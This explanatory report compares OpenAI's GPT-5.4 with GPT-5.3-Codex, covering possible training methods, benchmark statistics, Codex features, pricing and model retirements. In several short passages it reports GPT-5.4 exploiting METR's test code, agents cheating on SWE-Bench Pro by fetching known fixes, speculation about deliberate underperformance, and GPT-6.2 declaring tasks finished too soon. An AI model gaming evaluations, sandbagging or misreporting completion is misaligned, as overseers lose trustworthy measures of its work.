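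Meituan chose merging after its trouble with mixed training. It combined specialists in science and mathematics, code, and tool use. To reduce interference, it scaled the task vectors to similar sizes, dropped some of the changes as redundant, and erased changes that went against the direction most specialists had taken. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general skills and guarded against losses in areas such as safety. The final model scored 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, close to GPT-5's 80.6%, but only 59.4% on SWE-Bench, where GPT-5 had 74.9%. The merge may not have caused the low SWE-Bench score, because Meituan had trained its tool-use specialist on mathematical problems, not on software projects.

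The specialist model that performs best on its own does not always produce the best merged model. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that how long a specialist should train depends closely on the merging method, and cites earlier work in which overtrained specialists merged badly. Cohere likewise concluded that consistency between its specialists mattered more than how good each was on its own. OpenAI tuned its Codex models hard for one product, so they would not necessarily merge well.

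### What evidence could settle it

Benchmark scores do little to show which method OpenAI used. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex on one of OpenAI's coding tests and slightly worse on another. Xiaomi's student model also scored above its teachers on some tests and below them on others, but a jointly trained or merged model could do the same. The documented cases also combine methods. DeepSeek used copying and then joint training, and Cohere used merging and then reinforcement learning, so evidence for one method would not rule out the others.

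The best evidence for joint training would be a record of the tasks used in GPT-5.4's reinforcement learning. If it showed programming tasks with tests alongside office work and conversation, and no finished specialist model supplying answers or scores, only joint training would fit. The system card's passage about undoing changes is consistent with joint training, but GPT-5.4 could also have learned that behavior from a specialist model that was trained on it first.

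Distillation might show up in small habits. Someone could give GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 the same half-finished coding jobs and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. If GPT-5.4 had learned from GPT-5.3-Codex, their probabilities should be unusually close, even for choices that don't affect whether the tests pass, such as which search program to use. A close match would suggest distillation but not prove it, because two models trained separately on the same tasks and harness could develop the same habits.

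Weight merging would leave the clearest trace, but only people with access to the weights could look for it. They would subtract the common starting model's weights from GPT-5.4's and check whether the difference was close to a weighted sum of the specialists' task vectors, though later training would weaken the match. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex have different numbers of layers, nobody could have averaged them weight by weight, which would rule out direct merging. Distillation would still be possible, since a teacher and its student can differ in size.

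## Was GPT-5.4 as good at coding as GPT-5.3-Codex?

Judging by test results, GPT-5.4 was about as good at coding as GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's own results, it scored slightly higher on one programming benchmark and slightly lower on the other, and both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Outside tests gave mixed results. GPT-5.4's clearest improvement was in office work.

### OpenAI's scores

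OpenAI published these results for the new model, the specialist and the previous general model:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing code) | 57.7% | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 75.1% | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 75.0% | 74.0% | 47.3% |
| Toolathlon (long jobs across several programs) | 54.6% | 51.9% | 46.3% |
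| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 82.7% | 77.3% | 65.8% |
| GDPval (office work, wins or ties) | 83.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The summary table at the top of OpenAI's launch post has only five of these tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the one test on which GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, appears only in the full list of scores at the end. That may be why Willison wrote on release day that GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks. The full list also gives GPT-5.2 a slightly different Toolathlon score, 45.7%, without explanation.

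The 12-point gain on GDPval is too large to be due to chance. Even if OpenAI used only the 220 published tasks, the gap would be about three times its standard error, a measure of chance variation. GPT-5.4 also beat GPT-5.3-Codex by 8 points on an internal test of spreadsheet models for investment banking. But OpenAI had worked on exactly this kind of task, and it designed both GDPval and the spreadsheet test. On FinanceAgent, another test of professional work, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0%, two points above GPT-5.3-Codex but below the older GPT-5.2, which scored 59.5%.

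OpenAI ran most of the tests at xhigh reasoning effort in a research environment, which it says can give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

### How much the coding gaps mean

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error shows how large that variation typically is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

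Here $p$ is the share of tasks the model solved and $n$ is the number of tasks. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, $p$ is 0.577 and $n$ is 731, which gives 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The gap between two models contains the error of both scores. If the two scores were independent, its standard error would be the square root of the sum of their squared errors:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
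|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 731 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex | +0.9 points | −2.2 points |
| The same gap in tasks | about 7 | about 2 |
| Standard error of each score | 1.8 points | about 4.5 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.6 points | 6.4 points |

Both gaps are about a third of a standard error. By convention, researchers start to take a gap seriously when it is about two standard errors.

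This simple calculation assumes that each model tried each task once, which doesn't fit the published scores. One run of 89 tasks can give 76.4% (68 solved) or 77.5% (69 solved), but not 77.3%. Five runs of each task, or 445 attempts, can give both 77.3% (344 successes) and 75.1% (334). Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard also requires five runs per task. On SWE-Bench Pro, one run of 731 tasks can't give GPT-5.2's 55.6%, so OpenAI either averaged several runs there too or scored a slightly different number of tasks.

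A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging five attempts reduces the effect of that luck. The luck of which tasks are in the set remains, because five runs of 89 tasks are not 445 different tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists one entry for GPT-5.3-Codex at 77.3% with a 95% margin of ±2.2 points. That is narrower than even 445 separate tasks would justify, so the margin seems to cover only the variation between runs. If GPT-5.4's margin was similar, the margin on the gap between the two models would be about ±3.1 points, which is still larger than the 2.2-point gap.

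Shared tasks make the comparison more precise than the table suggests. Both models faced the same problems, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores together. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the gap. If GPT-5.4 alone solved $b$ tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved $c$, the standard error becomes:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If GPT-5.4 solved 40 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex missed, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 33 that GPT-5.4 missed, comparing the models task by task would lower the standard error of the gap from 2.6 points to 1.2. The gap of seven tasks, about 1 point, would still be smaller than the standard error. A seven-task lead would be convincing only if the models' results differed on no more than about a dozen of the 731 tasks.

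OpenAI published only totals, so outsiders can't count the tasks on which the two models' results differed, but so few differences would be surprising. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. If one model's results vary that often between attempts, two models are unlikely to get the same result on almost every task.

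OpenAI's chart of SWE-Bench Pro scores adds a little support for GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, notes that the model was slightly ahead at every reasoning effort, which makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation. But all the settings use the same tasks, so the results are not fully independent. The scores make it unlikely that GPT-5.4 is more than about four points worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on this kind of work. Terminal-Bench has too few tasks to rule out a larger difference in either direction.

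### The revised computer-use score

OpenAI reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified in February, and 74.0% for the same model a month later. The score rose because of a new API setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution. The model works from these screenshots, and shrinking them can make buttons hard to read or click. OpenAI also reported better click accuracy in early trials with developers who used the more detailed image settings.

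GPT-5.4's 75.0% is 10.3 points above the February figure, but 9.3 of those points come from the difference in set-up. The remaining point is about four of the 369 tasks. OpenAI stressed that GPT-5.4 had passed the human score of 72.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex had also passed it when given full-size screenshots.

GPT-5.2's score also rose between the two launch posts, from 37.9% to 47.3%. OpenAI explained only GPT-5.3-Codex's increase, but the two increases are almost the same size, so the new image setting is the likely reason for both. In both posts, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost 27 points higher than GPT-5.2. OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its first general-purpose model with native computer use, but nearly all of the improvement over GPT-5.2 was already present in GPT-5.3-Codex, the specialist coding model.

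### Independent tests

The testing company Vals AI ran both models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness, Terminus 2. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.0% and GPT-5.4 at 58.4%, a difference of five tasks. The comparison was not quite equal because Vals AI used high reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 on this test, according to its *GPT 5.4 (xhigh)* (2026), and xhigh for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *GPT 5.3 Codex*. Vals AI also gives a standard error of 5.25 points for GPT-5.4's score, so the five-task difference could easily be chance.

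The harness affected scores more than the choice between these two models did. Willison's *Terminal Bench 2.0* (2026) analysed 10,947 attempts from 27 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.3-Codex scored from 65.5% in the Terminus 2 harness to 77.3% in Droid. Wizwand's collection of published results, *Agentic Task Completion on Terminal-Bench All 2*, lists GPT-5.4 at high effort with 47.2% in the OpenCode harness and 71.9% in Codex. The research group Epoch AI reports results for each pairing of model and harness for this reason (Epoch AI, *Terminal-Bench*).

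The closest matches between the two models on this benchmark are these:

| Who ran it, and in which harness | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own runs | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 64.0% | 58.4% (high effort) |
| Other runs, Terminus 2 | 65.5% | 62.9% (high effort) |
| Other runs, Codex or Simple Codex | 75.6% | 71.9% (high effort) |

GPT-5.3-Codex is ahead in every row, by two to six points. This is some evidence that it was slightly better at these 89 tasks, but GPT-5.4 ran at a lower effort than OpenAI's xhigh setting in three of the four comparisons. The rows also all use the same tasks, so they can't show whether the lead would hold on others.

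The benchmark's own leaderboard is less useful for comparing the two models, because different teams entered them with different harnesses. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists the top twenty from the spring, with GPT-5.4 at 81.8% in ForgeCode and GPT-5.3-Codex at 78.4% in SageAgent. No harness on that list ran both models. GPT-5.4's ForgeCode entry is also missing from Snorkel AI's later top ten, where its score would have put it sixth.

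Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found GPT-5.4 better overall. On its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks of economically useful work, *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports 57 points for GPT-5.4 and 54 for GPT-5.3-Codex, both at xhigh. It also reports that GPT-5.4 scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench Hard, a different selection of command-line tasks, and on the company's coding index. The article attributes these scores to GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version, apparently by mistake. Mowshowitz gives nearly the same cost for running the index with plain GPT-5.4, and the model listing *GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* shows 56.8 points for that version.

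GPT-5.4 scored better, but running the index with it cost Artificial Analysis $2,950, 79% more than the $1,650 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4's price per token was at most 43% higher, so it must also have used more tokens, or more of the costlier output tokens. OpenAI had called GPT-5.4 its most token-efficient reasoning model, but it was comparing the model with GPT-5.2.

Smaller tests also gave mixed results. On SlopCode Bench, which tests how well a coding agent handles changes to a program's requirements, Snorkel AI lists "GPT-5.3", most likely GPT-5.3-Codex, at 26.0% and GPT-5.4 at 23.5%. incompletedeveloper (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Can Code Games in VS Code, But There's a Catch*, asked several models to build Tetris, Snake, Pac-Man and Space Invaders from brief descriptions. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, beat both by a wide margin. One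 person's test of four games is weak evidence, although building a program from a vague request is closer to how many people use these models than fixing a known bug is.

METR also measured both models, GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.4 in April. It runs each task six times and estimates the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a human expert) that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.4's result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited the test code. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, reports 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if those runs counted as successes. The gap grew with later models. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.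 A scoring decision can therefore matter more than any likely difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Was it faster?

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.4 returned results faster than GPT-5.3-Codex at every reasoning effort. It estimated the waiting times with an offline simulation based on how its models behaved in everyday use. The simulation accounted for the tokens the model read and wrote and the time its tools took to run code. OpenAI warned that real waiting times could differ substantially.

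Vals AI found the opposite on Terminal-Bench, where it recorded 17 minutes and 8 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 8 minutes and 26 seconds for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though GPT-5.4 ran at the lower reasoning effort. Vals AI used a different harness, and the load on OpenAI's servers also affects speed, so the result doesn't disprove the claim for Codex users, but it does show that the speed advantage did not hold in every setup.

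GPT-5.4 may also have lost some points because it was slow, as the benchmark has time limits. In the results Willison analysed, GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time in 92 of its 445 attempts with Terminus 2, but only 29 with Droid. A model that takes twice as long is likely to hit the limit more often, and a task it could have finished then counts as a failure.

### Problems with the benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, tried to reproduce OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the model scored 54.7% in the command-line version of Codex and 50.5% in Terminus 2. The three-point gap between the two Codex results is more than three times GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex.

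CAIS also found that agents could cheat, because the programmers on each project had already solved the problem. An agent with unrestricted use of the shell could find the solution in the project's saved history or download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses before it ran its own tests, but warned that stronger models might find other routes. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention whether its runs had similar protection. The lower CAIS score doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 cheated in OpenAI's tests, since hardware, time limits and chance can also change a result by a few points.

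Models may also have seen the projects behind public tasks in training. Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, therefore keeps 276 tasks private. On its leaderboard, which Morph's *Terminal-Bench 2* reproduces, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the private ones. Familiarity may not explain the whole drop, because the private projects may be harder. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 41.0% on the public tasks on the same leaderboard, 15 points below the score OpenAI published, which is another sign of how much the set-up affects scores.

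Some of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks hardly help to separate two good models. In Willison's data, all 123 attempts to compile the game Doom for an unusual type of processor failed, while 121 of 123 attempts at one data-recovery task succeeded. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. Terminal-Bench's makers wrote that many tasks had become too easy and released a harder version 3.0, on which the best models at first scored about 34%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 now lead version 4.1 with 65.8%, and the best score on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer computer tasks, is 44.3%, according to Snorkel AI.

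### What users noticed

Mowshowitz considers benchmarks a poor way to choose between the best models and collected reactions from people who had used GPT-5.4. He judged it a substantial upgrade, including over GPT-5.3-Codex. In a poll of his followers, 40% of those who now chose GPT for coding said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. That surprised him because GPT-5.3-Codex had already been available.

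Yet GPT-5.4 showed no such jump on OpenAI's safety tests, which include difficult engineering and research problems. It did about 2.5% better on Monorepo-Bench, the test built from OpenAI's own code, but Mowshowitz read the overall results as a slight step back from GPT-5.3-Codex. He thought OpenAI might have tuned the model for common tasks, or that the model might be underperforming on purpose. He also found it plausible that GPT-5.4 was basically GPT-5.3-Codex turned into a general chat model, with much the same ability but more ways to use it.

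Many of the reactions he quotes fit that last explanation. Eleanor Berger found GPT-5.4 about as precise as GPT-5.3-Codex, perhaps a little better, and preferred its coding choices to any other model's. Danielle Fong found it at least as powerful as the last Codex model, with a better personality. A user called lennx could finally read what Codex wrote, and noticed that it was slightly better at judging what the user wanted and paid closer attention to a project's existing style.

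Others saw less progress. The user vslira gave GPT-5.4 a problem that GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to solve, and it got stuck at the same point. Still, it seemed to vslira as good as GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex app. Petr Baudis used GPT-5.4 and Claude equally for several days of ordinary software work, sometimes on the same task. He found GPT-5.4 much more pleasant than GPT-5.3-Codex, but it still misread obvious requests, added complexity he hadn't asked for and used up his weekly allowance faster.

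## What changed for people who use Codex?

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI began recommending GPT-5.4 for nearly all work in Codex, so users mostly no longer had to choose between a coding model and a general one. They also got a faster mode, a longer context window, a more efficient way to connect many tools, and a way for the agent to test web pages in a browser, but each token cost more. Some programmers still preferred GPT-5.3-Codex and protested when OpenAI removed it from their subscriptions in June. OpenAI has not gone back to separate Codex models since.

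### The choice of model

At the start of March, people who signed in to Codex with a ChatGPT account could choose from eight models. Five were Codex models: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex and three Codex versions of GPT-5.1. The other three were general models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.

Subscribers to the Pro plan had a ninth model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex for coding in real time. It ran on hardware from the chip company Cerebras and produced more than 1,000 tokens per second, fast enough for edits to appear almost at once. It could read only text and had a context window of 128,000 tokens.

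OpenAI had said that GPT-5.4 would simplify the choice of models, but at first the list got longer. The company added GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model for lighter work, later that month. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026), it then hid six older models on 7 April and planned to remove them a week later. That left GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and two older models, GPT-5.3-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.2. Pro subscribers could still choose Spark.

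OpenAI now advised programmers to start with GPT-5.4 and to use GPT-5.4 mini for jobs such as exploring a project's code, or for subagents, which handle parts of a main agent's work. On comparable tasks, the mini version used 30% as much of a subscriber's allowance as GPT-5.4, so the allowance lasted about 3.3 times as long.

OpenAI's guide, *Codex Models*, was less help with the remaining choice, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, it rated both models, and the newer GPT-5.5, five out of five for capability and three out of five for speed. It described GPT-5.3-Codex as a leading coding model whose abilities "now also power GPT-5.4", which gave users little reason to pick the older model.

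It's less clear which model the web version of Codex used. OpenAI announced in March that GPT-5.4 was available there too, but the May guide listed GPT-5.3-Codex as the only model for web tasks, and users couldn't change the default. If the guide was right, web users were still using the specialized coding model nearly three months after the models merged.

### Paying for speed

Typing /fast in Codex makes GPT-5.4 produce tokens up to 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI says the model and its intelligence stay the same. Programmers get the extra speed by spending more money or using more of their allowance, whereas Spark was faster because it used a smaller, weaker model.

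Users disagreed about how quickly fast mode used up a subscription. In *GPT-5.4 deep dive*, a guide and discussion on OpenAI's forum, people first reported three times the normal rate, then twice. One of them confirmed the second figure, but another still argued for the first after comparing how many turns a plan allowed with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In the API, the same speed cost twice the standard price.

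Fast mode also speeds up a whole job by less than it speeds up the tokens, because generating text is only part of the job. If Codex spends six minutes generating text and four minutes waiting for a project's tests to run, fast mode can cut the six minutes to four, but the tests still take four. The job then takes eight minutes instead of ten, at double the cost. Fast mode therefore makes the most sense when someone is waiting at the screen and the agent is mostly writing, and the least sense for a long job that runs overnight.

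OpenAI later improved the terms. On 30 July it introduced a Fast mode in the API that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, by then its leading model, at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for still twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). In November it also gave more people access to a mode called Ultrafast, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.

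### A million tokens of context

GPT-5.4 could take in up to a million tokens at once, but this was experimental in Codex. To turn it on, users had to change two settings: the size of the context window and the point at which Codex compacts the conversation. Users who didn't change them had the standard 272,000 tokens.

That was probably no more room than they had before. GPT-5.3-Codex has a 400,000-token window in the API and can write up to 128,000 of those tokens, which leaves 272,000 for input.

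The longer window also used up a plan faster, because a request over 272,000 tokens counted double against the user's limits. A request of 280,000 tokens, for example, counted as 560,000. The harness sent the whole conversation again at every step, so once an agent crossed the threshold, every step counted double until the conversation shrank below it. API customers paid a higher price above the same threshold, as Willison noted on release day.

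The value of the extra room depends on how well the model can use what is in it. OpenAI tested this with MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model receives a very long conversation in which a user asks an assistant for many pieces of writing. Some requests are identical, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and each gets a different poem. The model then has to reproduce a particular one of these eight "needles", such as the sixth poem. The score is the average similarity between its answer and the right text, so a partly correct copy gets some credit.

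GPT-5.4's score fell steeply as the conversation got longer:

| Length of the conversation, in tokens | GPT-5.4, eight needles |
|---|---|
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% |

The top row is roughly the upper half of the standard window. Almost everything in the other two rows requires the experimental window. A model that picked one of the eight poems at random would be exactly right 12.5% of the time, but would score somewhat higher because poems on the same subject share some wording. GPT-5.4 did better than that in the longest conversations, but nobody could rely on it to find the right poem.

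A second test, Graphwalks, showed an even larger drop. Its prompts contain a long list of connections between points, and the model has to follow them outwards from a given starting point. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the same as GPT-5.2's 94.0%, but 21.4% on prompts of 256,000 to a million tokens. The model has to combine facts from many places in the prompt, so missing one connection can make the answer wrong.

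Finding a function with an unusual name in a large project is easier than either test. But a long coding session resembles MRCR in one way. Each time the agent edits a file and prints it again, the conversation gains another version of nearly the same text, and only the latest is correct. An agent that recalls an earlier version may undo its own fixes.

The alternative, compaction, keeps the conversation short enough for the model to use well, but it discards detail. A million-token context could be better for reading a large body of code once, when the programmer doesn't know in advance which parts matter. For a job of many steps, the scores and the double charge are both reasons to use a shorter context.

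### Fewer tokens for tools

Coding agents can use many tools besides the command line, such as a company's calendar, database or list of reported bugs. Many of these connect through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking models to outside programs. Each program, called an MCP server, gives the model definitions that describe what its functions do and how to call them.

Before GPT-5.4, the prompt had to contain every tool definition from the start, even those the model wouldn't need. With many servers connected, the definitions could take up tens of thousands of tokens in each request. Tool search replaces them with a short list of the available tools. When the model needs a tool, it looks up the full definition, and the system adds it to the end of the conversation. The beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the system can keep reusing its earlier computation.

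OpenAI measured the saving on 250 tasks from Scale AI's MCP Atlas benchmark, with all 36 of the benchmark's servers connected. Tool search reduced total token use by 47%, and the model was equally accurate.

The 47% saving is for someone with 36 servers. A programmer who connects two or three has few definitions to leave out and will save much less. The bill may also fall by less than the token count, because the definitions would have been at the start of every prompt, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input it can reuse from an earlier request. Even so, the definitions take up room in the context window, and the long-context scores are a good reason to keep that room free. Tool search came with GPT-5.4 in Codex, while developers who used the API had to set it up themselves.

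### Testing a web app while building it

OpenAI also released Playwright (Interactive), an experimental skill (a set of ready-made instructions) for Codex. Playwright is a library for controlling a web browser from code. With the skill, Codex can open the app it is building, click through it, look at the result and fix problems.

Ordinary tests miss many faults of this kind. A test can confirm that a "buy" button sends the right order even when a picture covers the button on the screen. An agent that sees only code and test results would report the job as finished.

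OpenAI demonstrated the skill with a theme-park game that GPT-5.4 built from one prompt. The model generated the game's pictures and used Playwright to play it over several rounds. It laid and removed paths, built rides, moved the camera, and checked that guests, queues and figures such as the park's money responded correctly. The prompt had asked for this testing, and OpenAI chose which example to publish, so the game shows what GPT-5.4 can do with the skill but not how often it succeeds.

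Codex could soon do this without the separate skill. In April, OpenAI added a browser to the Codex app, at first so that users could comment on pages. With GPT-5.5, Codex could operate the browser too. A Chrome extension released in May let Codex work in several tabs at once, including on sites where the user was signed in.

### What a job cost

GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in the API. GPT-5.3-Codex cost $1.75 and $14, the same as GPT-5.2. For a job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, the costs are:

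$$\text{GPT-5.4: } 0.2 \times \$2.50 + 0.02 \times \$15 = \$0.80$$

$$\text{GPT-5.3-Codex: } 0.2 \times \$1.75 + 0.02 \times \$14 = \$0.63$$

If both models use the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4 costs 27% more. To cost the same, it would have to use about 21% fewer tokens, because 0.63/0.80 is about 0.79.

The input price rose by 43% and the output price by 7%, so the share of tokens GPT-5.4 must save to break even depends on the job. It must use 30% fewer tokens on a job that is nearly all input, and just under 7% fewer on one that is nearly all output.

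A coding agent also reuses much of its input, because each prompt repeats the one before. OpenAI charged $0.25 per million reused tokens for GPT-5.4 and $0.175 for GPT-5.2. If 180,000 of the 200,000 input tokens are reused, the job costs about $0.40 with GPT-5.4 and $0.35 with GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.4 breaks even if it uses 12% fewer tokens.

OpenAI justified the higher price by pointing out that GPT-5.4 needed significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.3-Codex was already economical, and Artificial Analysis paid 79% more to run its index with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.3-Codex. On those tasks, any token savings fell far short of offsetting the higher price. Developers who could wait could use OpenAI's slower processing at half the standard price, which would bring the cost of the example down to $0.40.

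### The end of GPT-5.3-Codex in ChatGPT plans

In late May, OpenAI announced that people signed in with ChatGPT could no longer select GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.2 in Codex. Many noticed only when the models disappeared, on 2 June according to one user. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, drew many complaints.

Most complaints were about cost or quality. One subscriber had been able to use GPT-5.3-Codex all day but now ran out of tokens within two hours. Others had kept it for small fixes because it was cheaper, and one new customer had planned to use GPT-5.5 for planning and GPT-5.3-Codex for writing the code. Several said the older model understood their projects better. One said GPT-5.5 made such a mess that they had to undo all its changes and start again with GPT-5.3-Codex. Another doubted that the newer models were worse, but had to write prompts very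 differently to get results as good. Some users asked OpenAI for a model dedicated to code.

People who were happy with GPT-5.4 had no reason to join that thread, so it can't show how common these views were. But the complaints about cost fit the higher prices and Artificial Analysis's bill. The complaint about prompts is also plausible, because OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.3-Codex closely to one way of working.

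A forum member who answered the complaints agreed that OpenAI should have communicated the change better and given more notice. Someone else recommended lower reasoning settings and wrote that the newer models worked very well at those settings. Users could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex by signing in with an API key and paying by the token. That annoyed some of them further, since it meant OpenAI was still running the model.

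Business customers had more warning. On 18 March, less than two weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, GitHub (2026) made GPT-5.3-Codex the first "long-term support" model in its Copilot assistant. It promised to keep the model until 4 February 2027 for customers on the Business and Enterprise plans, whose security reviews can take months. From 17 May, GPT-5.3-Codex was also to become the base model, which an organisation gets until it has approved others. GitHub said that a high share of the code GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for large customers survived in their projects, but gave no figure.

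OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from Codex for users on ChatGPT plans on 31 August, but kept both in the API. GPT-5.4 had been available on those plans for less than six months, not much longer than the specialist Codex model. Spark's end is harder to date. OpenAI still offered it to Pro subscribers in May. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, an entry in an independent directory of models, now marks it as deprecated and lists GPT-6.1 Sol, released in late September, as the replacement.

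### Did separate Codex models come back?

GPT-5.5, which arrived in Codex in April, was again one model for coding, computer use, office work and research. It used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the same Codex tasks, but its API price was so much higher that the work still cost about 20% more, The Decoder reported. The single-model arrangement may not be permanent, since OpenAI also shut down its original Codex model in 2023 in favour of general ones, then revived the name two years later.

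With GPT-5.6, OpenAI again offered several models, this time divided by size and price. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* lists Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, cheap one. The names refer to capability levels that carry over from one generation to the next. In Codex, Terra replaced GPT-5.4, and Luna replaced GPT-5.4 mini.

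The products also moved closer together. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT had already begun to outline its plan before a long answer, as Codex does, and to let users redirect it halfway. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, it merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for other kinds of jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

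OpenAI added a higher level called Astra on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the division in November with GPT-6.2, offering Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It released both models in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day.

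A Codex user in December 2026 therefore still has to choose a model, but the question is how much capability a job needs. The range of prices is much wider than in March. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compared the recent ones, and the last column applies them to the same job of 200,000 input and 20,000 output tokens, with no reused input:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
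|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $1.75 | $14 | $0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.60 |

The same job costs four times as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol is also slightly cheaper than GPT-5.3-Codex was, which partly addresses the complaints of June, at least for people who pay by the token. But per-token prices can be misleading when models need different numbers of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are only 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's, but Rojas reported that it beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

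Users of the new models had different complaints. Early testers of GPT-6.2 said the model went into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it could make the models better to use.

GPT-5.3-Codex is still running in the API. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 1 April 2027 and recommended GPT-6 Sol as its replacement. It recommended the same replacement for GPT-5.1, a general model.

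## What happened to the cybersecurity safeguards?

OpenAI carried most of the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.3-Codex over to GPT-5.4. The main change was that it stopped sending suspicious requests to a weaker model and began blocking some of them. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early dispute over California's new AI safety law, in which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules. OpenAI denied this, and no penalty appears to have followed.

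### Why better coding brings more risk

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. A model that can work out why a login page accepts the wrong password is useful to both the site's owner and a thief. Security specialists call such abilities dual-use.

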